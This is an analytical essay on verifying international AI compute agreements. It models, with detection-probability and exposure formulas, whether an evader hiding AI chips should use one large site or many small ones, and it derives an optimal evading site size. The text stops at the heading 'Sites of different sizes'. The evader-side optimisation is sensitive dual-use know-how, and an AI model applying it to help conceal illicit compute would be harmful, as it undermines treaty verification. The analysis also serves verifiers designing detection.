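# How many sites? Detection-probability and inspection-game models of dispersed covert computing

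## The choice between one large hidden site and many small ones

Models of dispersed covert computing have two parties. The evader is a state, company or group that secretly runs computing capacity in breach of an agreement or rule. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or rival state that looks for that capacity. The evader chooses how many sites to divide a fixed stock of AI chips among, and the verifier chooses where to look with limited means. The best number of sites is not obvious, because a small site attracts less notice than a large one but each additional site gives the verifier another chance to find something.

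Suppose an evader has 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The evader could install everything in one building, which would draw about 10 megawatts of power, or put 500 H100e in each of twenty buildings, which would draw about half a megawatt apiece. Let C be the total capacity, n the number of sites (physical locations that hold some or all of the evader's chips) and s = C/n the capacity of each site. With C = 10,000, the choice is between n = 1 with s = 10,000 and n = 20 with s = 500.

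### Why verifiers look for large clusters

*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to what another party does. Limits on training AI models are hard to verify because a training run is a computer program, which is easier to copy than a chip and harder to see from outside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements that would set such limits and finds that they rely largely on control of the hardware. Very few firms can make that hardware. ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced logic, so inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to its final address.

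Most of the chips also end up in places that are hard to overlook. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that large, declarable data centres hold about 99% of AI-relevant computing capacity, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* compares the biggest of these to small cities that use the output of entire power plants. A verifier who registers and monitors the large clusters therefore covers nearly all the capacity. The rest is undeclared chips that existed before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for these chips the part of verification most likely to fail as the capacity needed for a violation shrinks. But if the controls on new chips hold, C cannot grow after the agreement starts, and the verifier has to search only once for a fixed quantity.

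Koopmanschap and Barten describe these agreements as proposals. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published another proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to place nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can audit, and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, they delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The thresholds below come from proposals like these.

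### Registration thresholds and low-communication training

A registration threshold is the cluster size above which owners must declare a cluster so that the verifier can monitor it. The lowest in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is the monitoring threshold of 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) in an agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^17 operations a second, and Anthony Aguirre from 10^18. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so these thresholds are equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 chips.

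Sixteen chips is a small number, about what a university group might own. But the same draft prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 total operations, which 16 H100e at full speed would reach in about two years, 500 in 23 days, and 10,000 in little more than one day. A verifier enforcing that ban therefore has good reason to care about clusters far smaller than a commercial data centre.

Each of the twenty buildings in the example is well over the threshold of 16 and also over Miotti's, but under Aguirre's, which is the most generous of the three. A rule that applied Aguirre's threshold to one cluster at a time would therefore leave the split project unlicensed and unnoticed, although its total capacity is ten times that threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten avoid this by applying the threshold to combinations of chips, so undetected chips can break the agreement if their combined capacity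 exceeds it, wherever they are. Under this rule, the verifier still has to discover that the twenty buildings belong to the same project.

Until recently this gap had little practical importance. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, over links that were hard to supply outside a single building or campus. Low-communication training loosens this constraint by letting separated groups of chips train the same model while exchanging updates only occasionally. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about a hundredfold, and concluded that developers have less need for single vast data centres.

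Suppose the evader wants a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the Scher draft. All 10,000 H100e together would need about 116 days at full speed, while one building with 500 would need more than six years. The twenty buildings are useful to this evader only if they can train one model together. Low-communication training makes that possible but wastes some chip time. Koopmanschap and Barten list the technique among the trends that make any given threshold harder to maintain, along with algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing a dangerous model requires. Astral Codex Ten argues that if this trend continues until academic-grade hardware is enough, an agreement between parties who distrust each other becomes impossible, because "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers".

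### How much capacity could someone hide?

Public estimates allow for hidden stocks far larger than 10,000 H100e, though none of them counts hidden sites directly.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from data by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

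The bound is weaker than it looks because Epoch traced ownership, and a chip with a known owner can still be in an undeclared building, especially when the evader is a state with power over the companies on its territory. On the other hand, most of the untraced chips presumably do ordinary work for firms too small to appear in anyone's data. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch's catalogue of identified facilities accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although that project focused on the largest sites and did not try to be complete.

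The AI Futures Project considered the question from the evader's side in a supplement on covert projects, which a reader quoted in the discussion of further work on the project's *Plan A*. The project estimated that, if the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, a competent Chinese diversion effort that begins one year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing capacity (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The percentages refer to the world's stock at the start of the deal, which in the scenario is much larger than today's. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, which would fall inside the range only if the world's stock exceeded 107 million H100e. Applied to the present 20.2 million chips, counting each as one H100e for simplicity, the range would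 be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100e.

This estimate covers the chips the evader diverts before the agreement begins, not how many sites they then go to. In the same discussion, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors adds that the 1.5 million figure is "before accounting for detection". The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions on covert projects and remains very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing to Plan A, gives 1.5% in place of the range, but applies it to all existing chips in one passage and to China's alone in another, so the quoted sentence is the better guide.

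Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls, at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e with 90% confidence. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. These figures don't measure hidden capacity, because a smuggled chip may be used openly in a commercial data centre and a hidden site may hold chips that its owner bought legally. They do show that large quantities can leave legal channels and that much of the smuggling is undocumented, since indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100e, less than half of the median.

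An evader would need about 0.05% of the chips now in existence to have 10,000 H100e, which is half the low end of the AI Futures range. These estimates do not rule out such an evader.

### How small chances compound

The detection probability p of a site is the chance that the verifier finds it at some point while it is operating, so p depends on how long the site operates. A site with a 1% risk of detection each month has a detection probability of 1% over one month and about 30% over three years.

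Assume for now that the sites are independent, meaning that the discovery of one has no bearing on whether the verifier discovers another. (Twenty buildings with the same supplier and the same technicians would break this assumption.) The verifier misses a given site with probability 1 − p. It misses all n sites with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it finds at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

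If a verifier has an independent 1% chance of detecting each of 100 sites, it misses them all with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and finds at least one with probability of about 63%. Adding the 100 probabilities gives the average number of sites found, which is one, rather than the probability of finding at least one. The average is one even though the verifier often finds none, because it sometimes finds two or three.

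The table applies the formula to a range of assumed detection probabilities.

| Assumed p for one site | Chance of finding at least one of 20 | Chance of finding at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Now assume that the verifier has a 90% chance of finding the single building of 10,000 H100e. Twenty buildings are safer for the evader only if each has a detection probability below about 10.9%, roughly an eighth of the large building's, because 1 − (1 − 0.109)^20 is again 90%. If each small building had a 45% chance of being found, half that of the large one, the verifier would almost certainly find at least one of the twenty.

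The analysis so far assumes that finding one site defeats the evader. This assumption has some support, since a single undeclared cluster of 500 H100e would prove a violation under the Scher draft, and the people and papers in the building might lead inspectors to the rest. But if the evader splits its capacity equally among twenty sites, a verifier who only closes the building it has found removes 5% of that capacity. If each site also has a 5% chance of being found, the verifier has a 64% chance of finding at least one, but on average it finds one and the other nineteen keep running. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a detection. The chance of finding at least one site is the right measure for an agreement under which one find triggers a severe response, but it overstates the verifier's success under any weaker agreement.

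### Exposure

Powers of (1 − p) become clumsy when sites differ in size. It is easier to work with exposure, which is the detection probability on a logarithmic scale:

h = −ln(1 − p).

When the probability p is small, the exposure is nearly equal to it, with a p of 1% corresponding to an exposure of 0.01005. Exposure grows faster than p, reaching 0.69 at a p of 50% and 2.30 at 90%, and it is infinite when p is 100%.

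If the sites have detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the verifier misses all of them with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total exposure H of the project is

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ,

and the chance that the verifier finds at least one site is 1 − e^(−H). Exposures of independent sites add, and probabilities do not. For instance, an evader who runs one hall with an assumed p of 50% and ten small rooms at 2% each has a total exposure of 0.69 + 10 × 0.0202, or 0.895, and the verifier finds at least one of the eleven sites with a probability of 59%.

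In these terms the choice between one building and twenty becomes a comparison of two sums. Let h(s) be the exposure of a site of size s. The evader gains from splitting C into n equal sites if

n · h(C/n) < h(C).

With the assumed 90% detection probability for the large building, h(10,000) is 2.30, so the evader gains by splitting into 20 sites if h(500) is less than a twentieth of that, or 0.115, which corresponds to the 10.9% detection probability given earlier. If exposure were exactly proportional to size, total exposure would be the same for any number of sites, and splitting would make no difference. Splitting helps only where a site with half the chips has less than half the exposure. Power draw and cooling plant shrink with the number of chips, but every site, however small, needs its own staff, deliveries and purchases.

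## How the chance of finding one site depends on its size

The simplest curve that adds a fixed exposure to one that grows with the size of the site is

h(s) = a + k·s^b.

Here a is the per-site floor, the exposure that even a very small site has, and k·s^b is the exposure that depends on size. The constant k sets the level of this second term, and b sets how steeply it rises with size. Halving a site's size divides the term by 2 if b is 1 and by 4 if b is 2.

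If b is 1, two half-sized sites have the same total size-dependent exposure as one whole site, but the second site adds another fixed exposure, a, so splitting leaves the evader worse off. Splitting can help only if b is above 1 and a is small. Evidence about satellites and power supply is relevant to k and b, while evidence about people and purchases is mostly relevant to a.

Exposures also add across detection methods if the methods work independently. If we assume that satellites have a 30% chance of finding a site and informants have a 10% chance, the site's exposure is 0.357 + 0.105 = 0.462, which corresponds to a 37% chance of detection.

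### What a facility looks like from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten look for each detection method's "breaking point", the size at which it stops working. They rate satellites, aircraft, power monitoring and information from people against facilities of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e, both hidden and not hidden. The ratings are judgements based mostly on what a building of each size looks like to an outsider. The next table gives the physical facts behind them.

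| Site size | Continuous power draw | Cooling plant | How common the plant is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Usual on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | about 100 kW | Outdoor condensers | Similar air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings |

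Cooling equipment is the best clue in overhead imagery, though rows of backup generators and a nearby substation also help, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A facility of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling equipment of a building about ten times as large, and an analyst can notice the mismatch. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment is the kind found on any mid-sized hotel. At 100 H100e, the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior features.

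Cooling towers are the most useful clue for finding a site, but they make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, so this clue disappears over a narrow range of sizes. A power law such as k·s^b falls smoothly as sites get smaller, so one that fits the sites above that range will overstate the chance of finding sites just below it.

Power records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws nearly the same power at noon and at midnight, unlike most commercial buildings. At 10 MW a utility will certainly notice the load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, so the record alone does not identify an AI facility. At 100 kW the load is ordinary for a mid-sized business. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which a state can refuse if it is itself the evader. Such a state can also refuse access to its airspace, which aircraft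 need and satellites do not, although aircraft take sharper pictures.

The amount of power that a given number of chips needs is fairly well established. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW for each H100e. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips, and Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, allow 150 to 200 MW for a cluster of that capacity, including its servers and switches. A 10 MW facility could therefore hold 5,000 to 10,000 H100e. As hardware improves, the same computing fits in smaller facilities, so k falls even if the verifier's methods stay the same.

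### Clymer's classifier and its four misses

The claim that satellites can find a site of 10,000 H100e rests on a single test of a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. The program sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The two smallest are about the size of the 500 H100e buildings in the running example.

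Four misses out of four are weak evidence that the classifier cannot find small sites. A classifier that finds them 20% of the time would miss four in a row with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. Even a true detection rate of 53% would produce four straight misses about one time in twenty. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

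The four cases are even weaker evidence about steepness. Assume that the classifier finds a 10 MW site with probability 90%, an exposure of 2.30, and that it has no floor, since a program that looks at images gets no help from informants. If b is 1, exposure is proportional to power, and the four sites together have 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.54 of the exposure of one 10 MW site. Their total exposure is then 1.24, so the chance of missing all four is e^(−1.24), or 29%. If b is 2, the same calculation gives 76%. Missing all four is therefore likely if the curve is steep, but would not be surprising if exposure were proportional to power. Raising the assumed probability at 10 MW to 99% widens the gap, to 8% against 57%, but still does not settle how steep the curve is.

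The perfect score above 10 MW needs the same caution, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites behind it. If there were ten, a true detection rate of 74% would still produce a perfect score about one time in twenty. They also omit the false-alarm rate, which a verifier scanning a whole country needs to know. They concede that one open study shows that detection at this scale is possible but not what its limits are, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

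An agreement would make a much better test possible. Once owners have declared their clusters, the verifier has the addresses of many sites between 16 and 10,000 H100e, and it can run its image analysis on them as if it did not know what they were. That would measure the image part of k and b for sites that nobody is hiding. Hidden sites would be harder to find than the resulting curve predicts, but the test could not show by how much.

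### Searching without an address

It is easier to recognise a data centre in a satellite image than to find one by searching a whole country. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst warns that it may not be feasible to identify even hyperscale data centres (those of at least 50 to 100 MW) from scratch, because many of their buildings look too generic. Smaller ones may sit in existing commercial or industrial buildings and have no distinctive features.

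This view is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's, with a threshold at least five times higher. Part of the gap arises because Clymer's program decided whether a given image showed a data centre, while the Federation's analyst considered how anybody would come to look at the right building. The detection probability p in the model covers both looking at the right building and recognising it, so a classifier's hit rate is only an upper limit on its contribution to p.

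Overhead pictures work well once somebody knows where a site is. The people who commissioned a flight over Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, already had its location. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, though xAI had been offered permits for 15, and after public complaints the company began to dismantle the extra ones.

Epoch AI built its catalogue in much the same order. It starts with news, permits, company documents and existing databases, and uses images mainly to confirm and measure the sites it has found. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's explanation that some data centres will be so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them, and that many of those it misses may be smaller than 100 MW. Because Epoch AI went after the largest sites, the catalogue's 15% share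 of the world's AI chips is a poor estimate of p. The cooling capacity that Epoch AI infers from images can also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

Definitions of a single site also vary. Epoch AI's *data centers* page counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner. In the model here, two buildings at opposite ends of a town are two sites, each with its own floor on the chance of detection.

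Satellite images show construction better than operation. Construction passes through clearing, foundations, steel and roofing over many months, and the Federation's report uses these stages to check companies' announcements against what they have built. Images of a finished data centre show little more than parked cars. Old images are easier to obtain than new ones, so a verifier that starts work after an agreement can still see how a site was built, unless the evader moved into an existing building.

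### A very large site can still be hard to see

A September 2026 study by Teague and colleagues is a useful check on the assumption that exposure simply rises with size. It examines which sensors would detect an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100e, ten times the capacity in the running example.

Heat probably would not reveal a submerged cluster, except in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but ships and offshore wind farms produce similar tones, so the sound alone would be weak evidence. Satellites cannot see the cluster while it runs. Construction is much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, fewer can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster would need, and only a few shipyards could build the hulls, so a verifier could watch nearly all of these ships and yards.

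Repairs give the verifier more chances to detect a site. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and many common faults have to be fixed in person. Teague and colleagues conclude that a verifier would be more likely to detect the site while the evader was building or servicing it than while it was running. They give no detection probabilities, and their sensor calculations are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also consider hiding a site underwater less likely than hiding one on land, mainly because an underwater site is so hard to maintain.

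A site of 100,000 H100e can have modest exposure if the verifier starts looking only after the site is built, so k depends on when and how the verifier looks as well as on physics. Exposure is high while people build and equip the site, then continues at a low, steady rate while it runs, so a 1% monthly risk describes only the running period.

### Why every site has a floor

The best argument for a substantial floor comes from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which studies evaders who spread a training run over sites too small to need registration. Satellites would not find such sites, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would either. He has more confidence in reports from the people involved, since hundreds or thousands of locations need procurement, installation and maintenance, and anyone who does that work could report it. A single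 secure facility can in principle run with a small team, whereas a distributed operation gives the verifier a target that, in Rahman's words, is "proportional to its node count". In the notation used here, the total exposure of n sites includes n·a.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also wrote the Scher draft. He is optimistic about enforcing an agreement that his own institute proposes, although he acknowledges that no single countermeasure defeats a determined state. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It describes tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and argues that the evader could never guarantee that no technician would report the network. But the largest run in Rahman's results needs fewer than 5,000 sites, and the evader in the running example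 has twenty. So the argument might have little force in that example, even though it is close to conclusive for ten thousand sites.

Leases, power connections, deliveries and installation repeat with every site, but the evader has to buy roughly the same number of chips for one building as for twenty, apart from the extra needed because training across many sites is less efficient. Most of the risk of getting caught in the purchase is therefore the same for any n, and that part raises the evader's total exposure without affecting the choice between one site and many.

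The amount of repair work grows with the number of chips, but the minimum repair crew grows with the number of sites, so only the minimum crew belongs to the floor. Rahman calculates from Meta's figures that one hardware failure occurs about every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 10,000 H100e have a failure every five hours, wherever the chips are. In a single building, this keeps a resident crew busy. If the chips are split among twenty buildings, each has a failure only every four days or so, but somebody must still be ready to go there. The evader could send one crew to all twenty buildings, so fewer people would know about the project, but each of them would know about every site.

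Rahman also considers how long the project should last. A longer run gives people more time to talk, but for the same amount of computing a faster run needs more chips and more sites. If risk built up only at a steady rate per site, these effects would cancel, since twenty sites for one year and ten sites for two years both add up to twenty site-years. But installation adds a burst of exposure at each site, and ten sites need only half as many installations. Evaders who fear that burst would prefer fewer sites and longer runs, and Rahman expects some of them, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs.

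### A model of leaks

Suppose that m people know enough about a project to report it, that each has the same chance q of doing so in any year, and that they decide independently. Over T years nobody talks with probability (1 − q)^(mT). The exposure from leaks is therefore

h = −m·T·ln(1 − q),

which is very nearly m·q·T when q is small. The two factors that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, name as deciding whether whistleblower programmes work, the number of accomplices and their loyalty, correspond to m and q.

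Suppose a site needs five people whatever its size, plus one more for every 250 H100e. One building of 10,000 H100e has 45 insiders. A building of 500 H100e has seven, so twenty of them have 140. The next table gives the chance that at least one insider talks within three years, for three assumed values of q.

| Assumed yearly chance that one insider talks | One building, 45 insiders | Twenty buildings, 140 insiders |
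|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 34% |
| 1% | 74% | 98.5% |

The 95 additional people are the five-person minimum crews of nineteen more buildings. At q = 0.1%, each minimum crew adds 5 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.015 to the floor a. The number of other staff is proportional to the number of chips, so their total contribution to exposure is the same however the evader divides the chips.

Everything in the table depends on q. Across a hundredfold range of q, leaks go from being a minor nuisance to making discovery nearly certain. Rahman gives no value for q, and it can't be estimated directly from past secrets that came out, because any list of those omits the projects that nobody exposed and the people in them who kept quiet. An estimate from exposed cases alone will be too high.

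Assuming that every worker is an insider also overstates the verifier's chance of detection, since an electrician who connects a rack of servers may see nothing unusual. A low registration threshold helps here because an undeclared room with 500 H100e already violates the Scher draft, so a technician who can count servers and look up a registry has something to report. Each of the smaller sites that Rahman studies stays under the threshold and looks lawful by itself, so technicians there would have to know about the network before they had anything to report.

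An evader will pick people it trusts, and a state can threaten those who talk, so q may be far lower for a government project than for a company's. But staff who leave still know what they saw, so m grows with turnover even if the number of posts stays constant. One person's decision to talk can also encourage a colleague to talk, which violates the independence assumption.

### What rewards could change

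In the model, a whistleblower programme raises q. If rewards and protection tripled q from an assumed 0.1% to 0.3%, the three-year chance of a leak would rise from 13% to 33% for the single building and from 34% to 72% for the twenty sites. Exposure would rise by about 0.84 for the evader with twenty sites and 0.27 for the one with a single building, so a reward scheme makes splitting less attractive as well as making discovery more likely.

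The usual template is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties their reports lead to and protects them from retaliation. Rahman notes that it has recovered billions of dollars, and that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. He proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. The sums recovered show that some people respond to rewards, but they don't measure q, the share of those with knowledge who came forward.

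A scheme that gives whistleblowers a share of a penalty also depends on someone paying the penalty. A company can be fined, but a state that breaks an agreement may pay nothing, and its citizens may have no safe way to reach a foreign office. Rahman therefore rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state evaders but of low effectiveness against states. The Scher draft would add safe harbour for researchers who report secret projects, but it is uncertain how much that would help people who cannot leave the country.

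The main attraction of human sources is that a verifier could start using them quickly. Scher and Thiergart rate intelligence from human sources, including whistleblowers, as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, whereas verification built into chips or attached to them still has unsolved technical problems. Their verification layers also include staff interviews, which could reveal violations through inconsistencies between accounts. In the model, regular interviews would raise q even for people whom no reward could tempt to come forward, provided that they lie badly.

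### A curve with numbers, and where the numbers come from

If the floor is 0.02 (0.015 from the minimum crew and 0.005 from leases and deliveries) and the verifier has a 90% chance of finding a site of 10,000 H100e, then the steepness b determines k, and therefore the detection probability of every smaller site.

| Site size | p if b = 1 | p if b = 1.5 | p if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 90% | 90% | 90% |
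| 1,000 H100e | 22% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| 500 H100e | 13% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| 100 H100e | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The floor and the size-dependent part are equal at a size of (a/k)^(1/b), which is about 90 H100e for b = 1, 425 for b = 1.5 and 940 for b = 2, so the steeper the curve, the larger this size. Below it, most of a site's exposure comes from the floor, meaning people and paperwork. To find these smaller sites, a verifier gains more from informants than from better satellites.

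The result also depends heavily on the assumed 90% chance of finding the single large site. If the Federation's analyst is right about the difficulty of starting from scratch, or if the evader hides the site well, the true figure might be 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. At 50%, splitting into twenty sites helps the evader only if each has a detection probability below 3.4%, compared with 10.9% at 90%, so an evader who can hide one large site well has less reason to split it.

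Of the quantities in the model, only the physical inputs rest on measurement.

| Quantity | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw per H100e | Chip and server specifications, 1 to 2 kW | Known to within a factor of two |
| Exposure at 10,000 H100e | Clymer's classifier, one test on an unstated number of sites | Assumed |
| Steepness b | Four missed sites and the way cooling plant changes with size | A guess, probably above 1 |
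| Level k | Follows from the two rows above | A guess |
| Floor a | Rahman's argument that work repeats at each site | Real but unmeasured |
| Yearly chance q that an insider talks | None | A guess, uncertain by a factor of 100 or more |

Smaller sites are harder to see from outside, but there is less evidence for how much harder. Sites lose their cooling towers as they shrink, which suggests that the size-dependent part of the chance of detection falls faster than the number of chips. Nobody has measured how much of that advantage is offset by the part that doesn't depend on size.

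## Adding up the risk over many sites

An evader who divides C equally among n sites has a total exposure of n·h(C/n), so the verifier finds at least one site with probability

P = 1 − exp(−n·h(C/n)),

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x. Suppose that one find would end the project, so the evader wants P to be as low as possible. Suppose also that the sites are independent and that splitting wastes no computing. The evader then has only the number of sites to decide.

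### Exposure per chip

Since n = C/s, total exposure equals C·h(s)/s. C is fixed, so the evader does best with the site size that minimizes h(s)/s, the exposure per H100e. A firm that has to produce a fixed quantity in identical factories faces the same problem. It picks the factory size with the lowest average cost, and the quantity determines only how many factories it builds.

The curve with a floor of 0.02 and b = 2, from the earlier comparison of steepness, shows why the best site size for the evader can lie in the middle. Exposure per H100e is 0.00023 for a site of 10,000 H100e, 0.00004 for a site of 1,000, and 0.0002 for a site of 100. The evader needs ten sites of 100 to replace one of 1,000, and the verifier has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten, against 4.2% for the single larger site.

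### Splitting without a floor

If a is zero, exposure is k·s^b and the total over n sites is

H = k·C^b·n^(1−b).

The exponent 1 − b determines whether splitting helps. If b is above 1, the exponent is negative and each additional site lowers total exposure. At b = 2, twenty sites have a twentieth of the exposure of one. If b is 1, n drops out and splitting does not change total exposure. If b is below 1, each additional site raises total exposure, and at b = 0.5 twenty sites have about 4.5 times the exposure of one.

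Without a per-site floor, an evader with b above 1 would do best to keep splitting until it had one chip in each of 10,000 buildings, and the verifier would have almost no chance of finding any of them. The floor makes that a bad choice.

### The best site size with a floor

With the floor included, exposure per H100e is

h(s)/s = a/s + k·s^(b−1).

The term a/s falls as the site grows, because more chips share the same fixed exposure. If b is 1 or less, the other term does not rise with size, so a single site is best. If b is above 1, the other term does rise, and the sum has a minimum where its derivative is zero:

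−a/s² + k·(b−1)·s^(b−2) = 0.

Multiplying by s² gives k·(b−1)·s^b = a, and therefore

s* = (a / (k·(b−1)))^(1/b).

The derivative is negative below s* and positive above it, so s* is the safest site size for the evader. At s*, the size-dependent part of a site's exposure, k·s^b, equals a/(b−1). For b = 2 this equals the floor, a, so the evader stops splitting when half of each site's exposure comes from people and paperwork and half from what the site looks like.

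C does not appear in the formula for s*. An evader with 5,000 H100e and one with 50,000 would choose sites of the same size, and the larger evader would have ten times as many. The best number of sites is n* = C/s*, and the least total exposure is

H* = n*·a·b/(b−1).

Both grow in proportion to C.

### An example with 10,000 H100e

With assumed values of C = 10,000, a = 0.01, k = 4×10⁻⁸ and b = 2, the floor contributes 0.01n to total exposure and the size-dependent part contributes 4/n.

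| Number of sites | H100e at each | Exposure from the floor | Exposure from size | Total | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 98% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 50 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 44% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 65% |

The formula gives an optimal site size of s* = √(0.01 / 0.00000004) = 500, so the evader does best with twenty sites. Splitting the computing across twenty sites cuts the verifier's chance of detecting it from 98% to 33%, and splitting it further raises the chance again.

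The total changes slowly near its minimum. Ten sites and forty sites both give a total exposure of 0.5 and a 39% chance of detection, so an evader that uses half or twice the best number of sites raises its chance of detection by only six percentage points. A verifier should therefore not expect to predict the number of sites closely, even if it knows a and k.

Steepness matters much more. With the parameters of the earlier comparison (a floor of 0.02 and a 90% chance of finding the single building), the evader's best choice depends on b as follows.

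| Assumed b | Best number of sites | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 59% |
| 2 | 11 | 35% |

The best number of sites is a poor guide to how much the evader gains, since b = 2 leads to fewer sites than b = 1.5 but a much lower chance of detection.

For b = 2, the least total exposure simplifies to 2·C·√(a·k). A verifier who quadruples either the floor or k doubles the evader's least exposure, which in the example raises the chance of detection from 33% to 55%. The evader then does best with ten sites of 1,000 H100e if the floor was quadrupled, or forty sites of 250 if k was. If the evader kept its twenty sites in either case, the chance of detection would be 63%.

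Evaders have to guess a and k too, and a wrong guess about the floor can greatly raise their chance of being detected. If the floor is 0.01 but the evader believes it is 0.0001, it would choose 200 sites of 50 H100e, and the verifier would find at least one with probability 87%. If the floor is 0.0001 but the evader believes it is 0.01, it would choose 20 sites and face an 18% chance of detection, compared with 4% for 200 sites. A cautious evader that is unsure of the floor therefore has a reason to split less, and a verifier gains something from keeping the evader unsure how many people would talk.

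### Larger projects are easier to catch

Because least total exposure is proportional to C, each additional 10,000 H100e in the example multiplies the evader's chance of staying hidden by the same factor, 0.67. An evader who divides the compute to minimize exposure has an 18% chance of being detected with 5,000 H100e, 55% with 20,000, and 98% with 100,000.

The AI Futures Project's range for Chinese diversion is about 20,000 to 280,000 H100e at today's stock of chips. At the top of that range, discovery is practically certain under the assumed parameters, even with the best division into sites. With a floor of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the chance of discovery is 67% at the top of the range and 8% at the bottom.

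Limiting the evader's risk also limits its capacity. An evader who accepts no more than a 10% chance of detection can have a total exposure of 0.105. At 0.00004 per H100e, that allows about 2,600 H100e in five sites, a quarter of the capacity in the running example. If the sites could work together without loss, they would still exceed the Scher draft's training limit in less than five days.

A very small project is best kept at one site. With 700 H100e, two sites of 350 would have slightly more exposure than one of 700. The evader gains from a second site only above about 707 H100e. For larger projects, when C is not a multiple of s*, the best number of sites is one of the two whole numbers on either side of C/s*.

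Exposure is proportional to C only if h(s) stays the same as the project grows. If more sites led the verifier to search harder at each one, exposure would grow faster than C. If the verifier had to spread a fixed search effort over more sites, exposure would grow more slowly than C.

### Sites of different sizes

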